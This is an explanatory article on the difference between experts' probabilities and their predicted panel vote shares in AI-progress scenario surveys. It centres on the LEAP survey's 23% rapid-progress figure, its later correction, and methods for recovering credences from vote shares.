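# Forecasting AI progress with scenarios: predicting which scenario experts will choose versus giving probabilities

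## Four ways to ask experts about a future scenario

In scenario surveys, researchers ask experts about short descriptions of possible futures for artificial intelligence (AI), such as slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Some surveys ask each expert how likely each future is. Others ask what the panel itself will conclude when 2030 arrives. For instance, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked what percentage of their panel (LEAP) would choose each of three descriptions. A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability, and an expert who reasons without error can give very different numbers for the two. They look alike because both are percentages that add up to 100, and survey reports have sometimes presented predicted vote shares as probabilities.

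### Credences and scenarios

A credence is the probability a person gives to a statement being true. Titelbaum's textbook chapter, *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses the word to mean degree of belief or degree of confidence. Someone certain that it will rain has a credence of 100% in rain, and someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 50% in heads. Two experts can have different credences about the same event without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

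A scenario is a named written description of a possible future. Scenario writers usually aim to describe several plausible futures rather than make precise predictions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In one class, progress stalls, and AI systems quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours but are unreliable and depend heavily on human prompting and review. The report calls all four classes plausible, but that doesn't tell a reader how probable each one is, since one plausible future can be ten times as likely as another.

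Asking experts for those probabilities raises the question of what it means for a scenario to come true. If a scenario has ten details, each with a 90% chance of being right and independent of the rest, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Sceptics quoted in the 2026 review similarly complain that the plausible steps in a detailed AI forecast can add up to an implausible whole.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a possible world as a complete specification of whatever features matter in the context, and a proposition as the set of worlds in which it holds. Read literally, each scenario in a survey picks out a rather small set of worlds. Many worlds fall outside all the scenarios, such as one with superb programming systems and clumsy robots, or one where progress stops short of even the slowest description. An expert's credences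 in the scenarios as written could therefore add up to far less than 100%.

Surveyors avoid this problem by asking how likely each scenario is to be the best match, meaning the closest on the list to what happens, even if none describes it well. Barring ties, exactly one scenario will be the best match, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. But an expert might give "slow" an 80% chance of being the best match and only a 5% chance of being accurate, because "slow" is also the best match if AI achieves less than it describes. A headline announcing an 80% chance of the slow scenario would mislead anyone who then read the scenario.

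### One forecaster, four questions

Suppose that 100 experts will vote at the end of 2030, each choosing whichever of two scenarios, slow or rapid, best matches the state of AI. Ines, an invented forecaster who is not on the panel, answers a survey today. The surveyor could put the matter to her in four ways:

- **Choose one scenario.** Which of the two will be the best match?
- **Direct probability question.** How likely is each scenario to be the best match?
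- **Vote-share question.** What percentage of the panel will choose each scenario?
- **Plurality question.** How likely is each scenario to get the most votes?

Ines has a credence of 20% that rapid will be the best match. (If the scenarios are vague, this is her credence that she would judge rapid the best match if she knew everything about AI in 2030.) If rapid fits best, she thinks there is a 90% chance that 80 of the panel's 100 experts will vote for it and a 10% chance that only 40 will. If slow fits best, she thinks there is a 90% chance that 30 experts will still vote for rapid and a 10% chance that 65 will. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each of the four possible outcomes.

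| Best-matching scenario | Votes for rapid | Winner of the vote | Ines's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 80 | Rapid | 18% |
| Rapid | 40 | Slow | 2% |
| Slow | 30 | Slow | 72% |
| Slow | 65 | Rapid | 8% |

When asked to choose one scenario, Ines picks slow. This is her modal forecast, the scenario she thinks most probable, and it leaves out most of what she believes. She would have picked slow whether she gave rapid a 49% chance or a 1% chance. If a hundred forecasters shared her beliefs, a survey that asked them to choose one scenario would correctly show that none of them expects rapid progress, but it would not show that each gives it a one-in-five chance.

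To the direct probability question she answers 20% for rapid. To the plurality question she answers 26%, the sum of the two rows in which rapid wins the vote. And to the vote-share question she can answer 42%, the average number of votes for rapid once she weights each row by its probability:

0.18 × 80 + 0.02 × 40 + 0.72 × 30 + 0.08 × 65 = 42.

So one set of beliefs yields 20%, 26% and 42%, and all three answers are correct.

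The gap between 20% and 26% exists because the panel can be wrong. Ines thinks the panel has a 10% chance of error whichever scenario fits best, but she also thinks slow progress is 80% likely, so most of the errors she expects are votes for rapid. An equal chance of error in both directions always moves the plurality answer from the forecaster's credence towards 50%, and unequal chances can move it further. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an essay that separates the same three questions, titotal imagines someone with a 23% credence in rapid progress who thinks the panel will pick "rapid" with probability 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. That person's plurality answer is 36%.

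Most of the rise to 42% comes instead from ordinary disagreement among the panel's members. In the most likely row of the table, the panel reaches the right verdict, but 30 members still vote for rapid. If Ines had been sure that slow would fit best and that the panel would choose it by 70 votes to 30, her direct and plurality answers would both have been zero and her vote-share answer would have been 30%. The three numbers are certain to match only if she expects the panel to be both unanimous and right.

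### Resolution, and why panels do it

The vote-share and plurality questions call for metapredictions, which are forecasts of what other people will judge rather than of the event itself. A surveyor might use them because forecasters want their forecasts checked, and checking a forecast requires a resolution, a rule or act that settles what the correct answer was.

For many questions this is easy. An official statistic can settle whether unemployment stayed above 5%. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. The criteria fix in advance what forecasters are predicting and how the platform will score them. If what happened remains too unclear to apply the criteria, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. If what happened is clear but the question is defective, Metaculus annuls it. Nobody receives a score in either case.

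No agency publishes a figure that would settle whether AI has become "a capable assistant". A surveyor could replace that scenario with something that is measured, such as a test score or the number of driverless taxi rides, but then the forecast is about the test or the taxis. The alternative is to have people judge whether the scenario came true. Metaculus does this for some of its most important questions with Resolution Councils, individuals or groups whose verdict is final. A survey can do it by polling a panel on the closing date. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock go further and propose testing forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments about subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios.

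Resolution by panel makes a vague scenario scoreable, and it also changes what a forecaster has reason to report.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a person expects the best score by reporting their true credence. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work through the case of a forecaster whose credence is 60%. If she reports 60%, her expected score is

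0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If she exaggerates and reports 75%, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.75)² = 0.2625,

which is worse. The result is general. For a credence p and a report r, the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and a little algebra turns this into p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, when r equals p.

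Small changes to a scoring rule can destroy this property. Sempere and Lawsen show that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, averaged Brier scores over a question's lifetime in a way that rewarded exaggeration. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise closes with a "no" after a year. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the entire score if the event happens, but only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by stating 74%. Prizes can also reward misstated forecasts, even when the scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions with 30 rival forecasters, and found that even a forecaster who knew the true distributions could raise her chance of a top-three place from about 13% to 16% by distorting one answer.

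Propriety also depends on who resolves the question. Suppose the surveyor asks Ines for her probability that rapid will fit best, but scores her answer against the panel's majority verdict. Her credence is 20%, but she thinks there is a 26% chance that the panel will declare rapid the winner, so the Brier score now favours answering 26%. Answering 20% adds only 0.06², or 0.0036, to her expected penalty, so she may not bother to adjust. Still, scoring this way effectively turns the direct question into a plurality question, even though the wording is different.

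A vote share needs a different sort of rule, because the outcome is a quantity between 0 and 100 and Ines has to reduce her probability distribution to one number. The best number depends on how errors are penalized. Squared error penalizes the square of the distance between forecast and outcome, so her best answer is the mean of her distribution, which is 42 votes. Absolute error penalizes the distance itself, so her best answer is the median, the value that the outcome is as likely to fall below as above. Her median is 30 votes, because the table's 30-vote row has 72% of the probability.

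| Ines's answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 42 votes (mean) | 406 | 17.36 |
| 30 votes (median) | 550 | 12 |

Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so the 18% chance of 80 votes moves Ines's best answer much further towards 80 than it does under absolute error. The difference would be larger if Ines thought the panel was unanimous and infallible. Rapid would then get 100 votes with probability 20% and none otherwise, so her best answer would be 20% under squared error, matching her credence, and zero under absolute error.

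*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading the results can be when forecasters aren't told how their errors will be penalised. It simulates 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the median minimises expected absolute error and the statistician was reporting the mean. Reporting the median would have lowered her absolute error to 0.86.

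People who aren't told which number to report may give a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value), and readers can't tell which. Vote-share questions are open to this confusion. Murphy and colleagues score single-number forecasts by squared error, which is minimized on average by reporting the mean. But a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the online announcement of the panel, reasoned that someone 51% sure that 30% of panelists would choose a scenario should answer 30%, as should someone 99% sure, which amounts to reporting the mode. Under squared error, 30% is nearly right for the second person, but the first should also account for the other 49% of her probability, and her best answer might be far from 30%. Gneiting recommends that whoever sets the question either disclose the scoring rule beforehand, or specify the quantity wanted, such as the mean, and score the answers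 by a rule that fits it.

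## The 2025 expert panel question that was reported as a probability

On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, released the first findings from LEAP. One was that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a scenario of rapid AI progress. However, the survey question had asked the experts to predict how a panel would vote at the end of 2030, not to give the probability of that scenario. About three weeks later, after two readers objected, the institute reworded the finding.

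### The panel and the scenarios

Murphy and colleagues recruited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. By the time of the report, 339 experts had completed at least one of three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The same surveys went to 60 superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earned about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Reweighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed the results.

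The scenario question was part of the first survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* dates to the summer of 2025. The question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 in terms of what AI systems would be able to do, whether or not anyone was using them that way. A capability counted only if some system had it reliably, and at a computing cost no higher than a human professional's pay for the same time.

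| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into days, weeks or months |
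| Household robots | Robots load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

The full descriptions ran to several paragraphs each and also covered songs, novels, customer service, driverless cars and factories.

### What respondents had to answer

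The survey asked for a forecast of vote shares, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the general level of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute plans to settle the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or another with a similar make-up, to choose.

Other parts of the text could easily have misled respondents. The instructions acknowledged that people might expect slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others, then asked respondents to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views". Following that instruction meant thinking about AI and picking one scenario, whereas answering the question meant thinking about the other panelists and dividing 100 points among three scenarios. The text didn't mention the panel again until the resolution rule, which came after the scenario descriptions.

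Respondents also read in the rule that the voters would be 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. This information is useful for predicting the vote but isn't needed to estimate the chance of rapid progress. The experts who answered the first three surveys were a different mix, with about 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. The mismatch may not have mattered much, since Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts hardly differed between the expert groups.

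The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate. A quarter of the experts put rapid progress at 10% or less, and a quarter put it at 30% or more. Superforecasters averaged 14% for rapid progress, and the public averaged 26%.

### One number, three descriptions

In the report as first released, Murphy and colleagues described this result in three ways that do not agree.

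| Where the wording appeared | Wording | Kind of question it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The survey itself | "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario | Vote-share question |
| Footnotes to the main findings | "the probability that LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario | Plurality question, on the most natural reading |
| Main text | "a 23% chance" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario | Direct probability question |

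Some passages were correct. One footnote quoted the question word for word, and the caption of the results chart referred to a proportion of panelists. But in another footnote, the authors wrote that they had averaged the answers because respondents "assign probabilities that sum to 100%". Vote shares also add up to 100%, which may have caused the confusion. The authors classified a very similar question, about the percentage of panelists who would call a given weakness of AI a serious limitation, as a point estimate rather than a probability.

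A separate mistake was leaving out that the question asked which scenario would be the best match. The main text mostly included this, using the phrase "most closely mirrors", but when comparing experts with the public, the authors wrote only of the chance that each group gave the rapid scenario. The institute's online announcement also left it out, giving a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes every human software engineer. Even if 23% were a probability, it would be the probability that this scenario was the best match, not that it would come true.

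### From the first objection to the correction

The dispute grew out of an argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer there, had put the chance of the rapid scenario at less than 1 in 10,000. David Mathers, a superforecaster who worked for the institute but not on this survey, told her that the LEAP percentages were the probabilities experts gave the scenarios and that she should revise her own estimate, so she checked the report.

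Bouchard set out her objections in a post of 14 November, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). At first, her main complaint was that even the slow scenario described too much progress. The same day, she added the exact wording of the question and pointed out that the report had presented predicted percentages of panelists as probabilities.

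Murphy replied beneath the post, in a personal capacity, and agreed that the results needed the "best matching" qualifier. But Murphy argued that with the qualifier they could still be presented as probabilities, because the question relied on intersubjective resolution. This method scores people by comparing their answers with those of others when there is no independent record of the truth.

The appeal does not fit the report very well, because the appendix classes the 2030 vote as "ground truth" and a footnote states that no question in the first three surveys used intersubjective resolution. But the label matters less than the incentive. People who are rewarded for predicting a vote accurately have a reason to predict the vote, and the number they report is still a share of voters.

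Bouchard answered with the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Volcanologists will hardly disagree about that, so the true figure will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should therefore answer 100%, she argued, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%, so neither answer is the person's probability of an eruption.

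She then applied the example to AI. Suppose a respondent sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap to superhuman AI by the end of 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. Should they answer 100%, because the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario in the likelier case? Or should they answer 51%, which is their probability of rapid progress but not what the question literally asks for?

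Under squared error, which the institute uses for such forecasts, the best answer is 51%, the average of the two outcomes. In the volcano case, a predicted share can also serve as a probability, because the judges will be unanimous and right. But the respondent has to know that the surveyor wants an average, and Bouchard, who had studied the question closely, could not tell whether that was what the surveyor wanted.

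It is also much harder to judge whether a scenario has come true than whether an eruption has happened. Bouchard read the slow scenario as AI that nearly or fully matches human general intelligence, while Murphy mentioned that some respondents thought it had already come true in 2025. If careful readers of the same text can disagree this much, a forecaster has good reason to expect a split vote in 2030, whatever AI can do by then.

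Mathers, one of the forecasters who had answered the survey, admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would win a plurality of the panel. He called his mistake "decent evidence that the question is too confusing to be useful". He also asked readers not to assume that the survey's designers had misunderstood their own question. Bouchard thanked him and replied that the report contained the same mistake.

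Bouchard says she could not persuade the institute that its figures were not probabilities. titotal took up the case with Murphy and Karger, and also argued that if the people who wrote the report could confuse a belief about AI, a belief about the winner of a vote and a prediction of vote shares, many respondents probably had too. titotal thought this especially likely because the question filled three and a half pages, mostly with scenario text that took effort to absorb.

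The report contains some further evidence for this. Murphy and colleagues had dropped a question about AI in schools because respondents had interpreted it in opposing ways, so misreadings did occur on a serious scale in these surveys. They also printed eight extended examples of the reasons respondents gave for their scenario forecasts. Seven are only about AI. One respondent, for instance, expected "a roughly ~35% chance of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which the respondent defined as AI able to automate all remote work) by the end of 2030. In the eighth, the respondent considers how people will judge the outcome, and predicts that opinion will stay divided because AI will excel at some tasks and fail at closely related ones. This evidence is weak, because Murphy and colleagues chose which examples to print and a respondent could think about AI first and work out the votes afterwards,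 though seven of the eight examples show no sign of that second step.

By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and the announcement. titotal, who published an account a few days later, counted three corrected references. In the revised text, experts on average expect that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" rapid is the closest match. The new wording accurately describes the question as one about votes, but Mathers had another question in mind when answering it. Nobody knows how many others did too, so the 23% averages answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

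### The authors' defence

Murphy and Karger asked about votes partly because a vote gives the institute something to score, which is the usual reason for resolving questions by panel. Scoring matters a good deal to LEAP, which pays prizes for accuracy and aims to find out whether people who forecast well in the short run should also be trusted about the long run.

titotal accepted the case for including some questions that the institute can score, but wanted to know what the experts believed as well. The same survey shows that the institute could have asked. Its next question was about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, and it requested a probability for each of six levels. The institute told respondents that it would never resolve this question because the matter was "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of accurate forecasts. It could have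 treated the scenarios in the same way, or asked about them twice.

Karger argued that a panel deserves more trust than any one of its members. He imagined a stubborn expert called Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario no matter what happens with AI. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but Karger would still find it useful to know what Bob expects his peers to say. That prediction separates Bob's views from the panel's, and a researcher can reward him if it is accurate.

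This is a good reason to ask Bob about his peers, and it also shows what went wrong in the report. Suppose Bob predicts that 25% of the panel will choose rapid. The original wording would have presented this as his giving a 25% chance of rapid progress, although he is certain to call the progress rapid himself. titotal doubted that a single question could separate people's views about AI from their views about the panel. Two people might both give the panel a 50% chance of declaring progress rapid, one because she is unsure about AI and trusts the panel, the other because he thinks its members will answer at random.

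Karger also objected to the attention this one question was getting. He told titotal that the report had five main findings, each backed by several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. The report mostly supports this. The finding closest to the scenario question is that experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do, and the report backed it with two other comparisons, which used questions about employment and mathematics rather than about how colleagues would vote. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. The median expert also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance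 by 2040.

The scenario question was one of the few on which the public gave a higher number than the experts. Without it, the other finding that experts expect faster progress than the public would look slightly stronger.

But the error affected the figure that many readers most wanted. Only a few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress broadly, and titotal thought this one came closest to the question of whether AI would soon transform the world. The announcement had cited the result twice. Murphy described LEAP as a portfolio of questions, though most people who read a headline figure never see the other questions. Murphy also said that even some people at the institute found the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest.

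### How others repeated the figure

Later accounts depended heavily on which version the writer had seen. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a December commentary, repeated the corrected sentence about what 23% of panelists will say.

A hurried reader could misread the corrected sentence as saying that 23% of experts expect rapid progress. The report does include a share of experts that is coincidentally also 23%, but it refers to those whose median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. A summary by the news site Aigazine puts shares of experts and probabilities close together, which makes them easy to confuse. It lists the "23% of experts" who expect AI to solve FrontierMath shortly before the "60% odds" that experts assign to success on a Millennium Prize Problem.

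The institute's announcement has the corrected wording, but the automated summary below it still says the experts assigned "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress by 2030.

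## Working back from a predicted vote share to a probability

A predicted vote share carries some information about a forecaster's probability, because a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is more likely will usually predict more votes for it. To work out her probability from her prediction, a reader would also need to know how she expects the panel to vote if progress is rapid and how she expects it to vote if progress is not, and LEAP didn't ask forecasters for either.

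### The formula for two outcomes

Take the simplest case, in which rapid progress either is the best match or isn't. Let p be the forecaster's credence that it is. Let h (for hits) be the share of the panel she expects to choose rapid if rapid does fit best, and f (for false alarms) the share she expects to choose it if something else does. Her predicted share s is the average of h and f, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

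s = ph + (1 − p)f.

Subtracting f from both sides leaves s − f = p(h − f), so

p = (s − f) / (h − f).

Ines, the invented forecaster, has a 20% credence in rapid progress. If the rapid scenario fits best, she expects it to get either 80 or 40 votes out of 100, with a probability-weighted average of 76. If the slow scenario fits best, she expects the rapid one to get 33.5 votes on average. Her predicted share for the rapid scenario is 42%, so the formula gives (42 − 33.5) / (76 − 33.5) = 0.2, which matches her credence. Besides her predicted share, the formula needs only the two averages, not her other beliefs about the panel.

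The formula works only if s is a mean, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses. If we use Ines's median prediction of 30 votes instead, the formula gives a credence of −8%.

Now take a forecaster who predicts that 23% of the panel will choose rapid, the same figure as the LEAP average. If she expects 90% of the panel to choose rapid when it fits best and 5% to choose it when it doesn't, her credence is

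(0.23 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.21.

If she expects false alarms from 20% of the panel instead of 5%, it is

(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.04.

Both versions of the panel are fairly competent, and a reader would have little basis for choosing between them. Yet one implies that she gives rapid progress a one-in-five chance, and the other implies about one in 23. In the second case, 19 of the 23 percentage points come from votes she expects in worlds where rapid progress is not the best match.

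The false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate here because the forecaster thinks the worlds where false alarms can happen are much more likely. Raising f by one point lowers p by about (1 − p)/(h − f) points, and raising h by one point lowers it by about p/(h − f). In the 21% case, p falls by about 0.93 points and 0.25 points respectively. So when the forecaster thinks a scenario is unlikely, her estimate of how many people will choose it wrongly matters more than her estimate of how many will recognise it correctly.

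### The same correction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct disease surveys for errors in the tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method. In these surveys, s is the share of people who test positive, p is the share who actually have the disease, h is the test's sensitivity (the proportion of real cases it detects), and f is its false-positive rate.

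In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study compared such a test with a more reliable one. The rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly gave a positive result for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. One false positive more or fewer would have changed the estimate a great deal.

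Edwards and colleagues suggest that researchers without validation data try a range of plausible error rates and discard any that produce a prevalence below 0% or above 100%. The same check works for vote shares. A forecaster who expects 90% hits and 30% false alarms can't consistently predict a 23% share, because she would predict 30% even if she were certain rapid would not fit best. If she thinks rapid will get more votes when it fits best than when it doesn't, then predicting 23% commits her to a false alarm rate (f) of at most 23% and a hit rate (h) of at least 23%.

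An epidemiologist needs a test's actual error rates, which a validation study measures, but a reader decoding a forecast needs the error rates that the forecaster had in mind, even if she was wrong about them. Election forecasters can base such expectations on past results, but no panel has yet voted on the state of AI in 2030. Even when one does, its vote will show how that panel behaved in one outcome, not what forecasters had expected of it in 2025.

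### What a share alone can establish

Without any information about h and f, a predicted share of 23% is compatible with every possible credence.

| Credence in rapid | Votes for rapid if it fits best | Votes for rapid if it doesn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |
| 90% | 25% | 5% | 23% |
| 100% | 23% | any | 23% |

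The last two rows require a panel that mostly fails to notice rapid progress. Suppose a reader rules that out and assumes the forecaster expects at least 60% of the panel to choose rapid if it fits best. These hits alone then contribute at least 0.6p to the predicted share. That can't exceed the full 23%, so p is at most 0.23/0.6, or 38%.

That assumption gives no lower limit, because all 23 points could still be false alarms. A lower limit requires a cap on f. If the forecaster expects false alarms from no more than 10% of the panel, her credence is at least (0.23 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 14%. Together, the two assumptions put her credence between 14% and 38%.

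Even these assumptions are less safe than they look, because rapid needs only to match slightly better than moderate. A panel would almost certainly recognize a world that fitted the whole rapid description, but it might split almost evenly over a borderline one. A forecaster who thinks any win for rapid would probably be narrow should therefore expect an h not far above 50%. She should likewise expect many false alarms if moderate wins narrowly.

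The formula becomes less useful as h and f get closer. Each percentage point in the predicted share corresponds to 1/(h − f) points of credence, which is 1.2 points when h is 90% and f is 5%, but 5 points when h is 50% and f is 30%. If h and f are equal, as they would be for a panel that votes at random, the predicted share is the same whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

Readers might hope to know at least whether the predicted share is too high or too low as an estimate of the credence. The difference is

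s − p = f − p(1 − h + f),

so the share overstates the credence when p is below f/(1 − h + f) and understates it when p is above. At that value, the votes that the forecaster expects rapid to gain through false alarms exactly equal the votes she expects it to lose through misses. The crossover is at 33% if h is 90% and f is 5%, at 50% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, and at 67% if it is 20%.

The 23% is an overestimate in these examples, but it can also be an underestimate. If the forecaster expects the panel to be reluctant to call progress rapid, with 60% hits and 5% false alarms, the crossover falls to 11% and her credence is 33%, ten points above the share she predicts. Murphy's argument that LEAP's averages could be presented as probabilities therefore requires, besides the "best matching" qualifier, that the experts expected a panel that was unanimous and right, or one whose errors cancelled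 out.

### Three scenarios and a response matrix

LEAP had three scenarios, so two error rates are no longer enough, because a panelist who should choose moderate can err in either direction. The forecaster instead needs a response matrix, a table that shows, for each scenario that might fit best, the share of the panel she expects to choose each of the three. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

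| | Slow fits best | Moderate fits best | Rapid fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for slow | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Votes for moderate | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Votes for rapid | 5% | 15% | 70% |

Each column adds up to 100%, because every panelist chooses one scenario. To predict the vote share for slow, the forecaster multiplies each entry in the first row by her credence in that column's scenario and adds the results. She does the same for the other rows. In matrix notation this is s = Ap, where A is the table, p is the list of her three credences, and s is the list of three predicted shares.

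Going backwards means solving three equations for three unknowns. The institute's preliminary averages, from 361 experts, were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid, slightly different from the published figures. With the matrix above, the equations are

0.75 × slow + 0.15 × moderate + 0.05 × rapid = 0.298,

0.20 × slow + 0.70 × moderate + 0.25 × rapid = 0.479,

0.05 × slow + 0.15 × moderate + 0.70 × rapid = 0.223.

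The credences add up to 1, so moderate can be replaced by 1 − slow − rapid. The first and third equations then become

0.60 × slow − 0.10 × rapid = 0.148,

−0.10 × slow + 0.55 × rapid = 0.073,

and the solution is about 28% for slow, 54% for moderate and 18% for rapid.

These are close to the predicted shares, but a different, equally plausible matrix can give a completely different result.

| Response matrix | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
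|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| If moderate fits best, 60% choose moderate and 25% choose rapid | 26% | 69% | 5% |
| If slow or rapid fits best, 15% more of the panel choose moderate instead | 39% | 33% | 28% |

The predicted vote shares are the same in all three rows. The second row changes how one panelist in ten votes in one of the three outcomes, and the credence in rapid falls from 18% to 5%. In the third row, the panel tends to favor the middle option, as is common in surveys. Moderate gets nearly half of the predicted votes in that row, but slow is the most probable scenario.

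Machine-learning researchers use the same equations when they estimate how common each category is in a collection from the output of an imperfect classifier, such as the share of favourable reviews. They call this task quantification. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) describes most quantification methods as ways of solving these equations, with a matrix of error rates that researchers estimate from cases whose category they know.

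Sometimes a forecaster's probabilities can't be recovered from her predicted vote shares. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives the extreme example of a classifier that puts everything in the first of two categories, so its output is the same whatever the collection contains. A forecaster might similarly expect the panel to vote the same way whether moderate or rapid fits best. We could then work out her probability for slow and her combined probability for the other two, but not how she divided it between them.

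Other answers imply impossible probabilities. Suppose a respondent predicts 10% for slow, 85% for moderate and 5% for rapid. With the first matrix, the implied credences are −12%, 132% and −20%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies for results like this. One is to set the negative values to zero and rescale the rest, which here would leave the respondent certain of moderate progress. Another is to find the valid probabilities that best fit the respondent's prediction.

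Someone who accepted the first matrix and was certain that the moderate scenario would fit best would predict 70% of the votes for it. A respondent who predicts 85% must have expected a different pattern of voting or answered a different question. In an expert survey, it is more useful to treat such answers as a warning than to try to correct them.

### Averages and medians

The calculation so far has treated the average LEAP expert as one person. This is valid if all the experts share a response matrix. Each expert's shares are then weighted sums of that expert's credences, with the same weights for every expert, so averaging the shares gives the same result as calculating shares from the average credences.

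If the experts expect different things of the panel, the calculation can fail even when the reader knows the average of their expectations. Imagine two forecasters:

| | Credence in rapid | Votes if it fits best | Votes if it doesn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 5% | 23% |

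Putting the averages into the formula gives (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 28%, but the average credence is 20%. The formula overestimates because the forecaster who gives rapid progress a higher probability also thinks the panel is better at recognising it. If views about the panel were unrelated to views about AI, the average matrix would give the right answer for a large group.

In practice, a person's predicted vote share for a scenario is probably related to the probability they give it, because both depend on how they read the scenarios. Bouchard and some of the LEAP respondents read the slow scenario very differently. People who differ that much will give different probabilities and expect different votes from a panel looking at the same AI systems.

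Medians are worse when there are three scenarios, because each predicted share depends on all three credences, and the forecaster in the middle for one scenario may be at the extreme for another. With two outcomes and a shared h and f, a median is harmless. Forecasters with higher credences always predict higher shares, so the forecaster with the median credence also predicts the median share.

Suppose that three forecasters share the first matrix, and each is certain of a different scenario. The median credence is 0% for every scenario, because two of the three forecasters rule it out. The median predicted shares are 15% for slow, 25% for moderate and 15% for rapid, which add up to only 55%. Solving the equations with these shares gives credences of 14%, 27% and 15%, although the true medians are all 0%. Murphy and colleagues used medians for most questions but means for this one, so the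 equations can at least be applied to their figures.

### titotal's example

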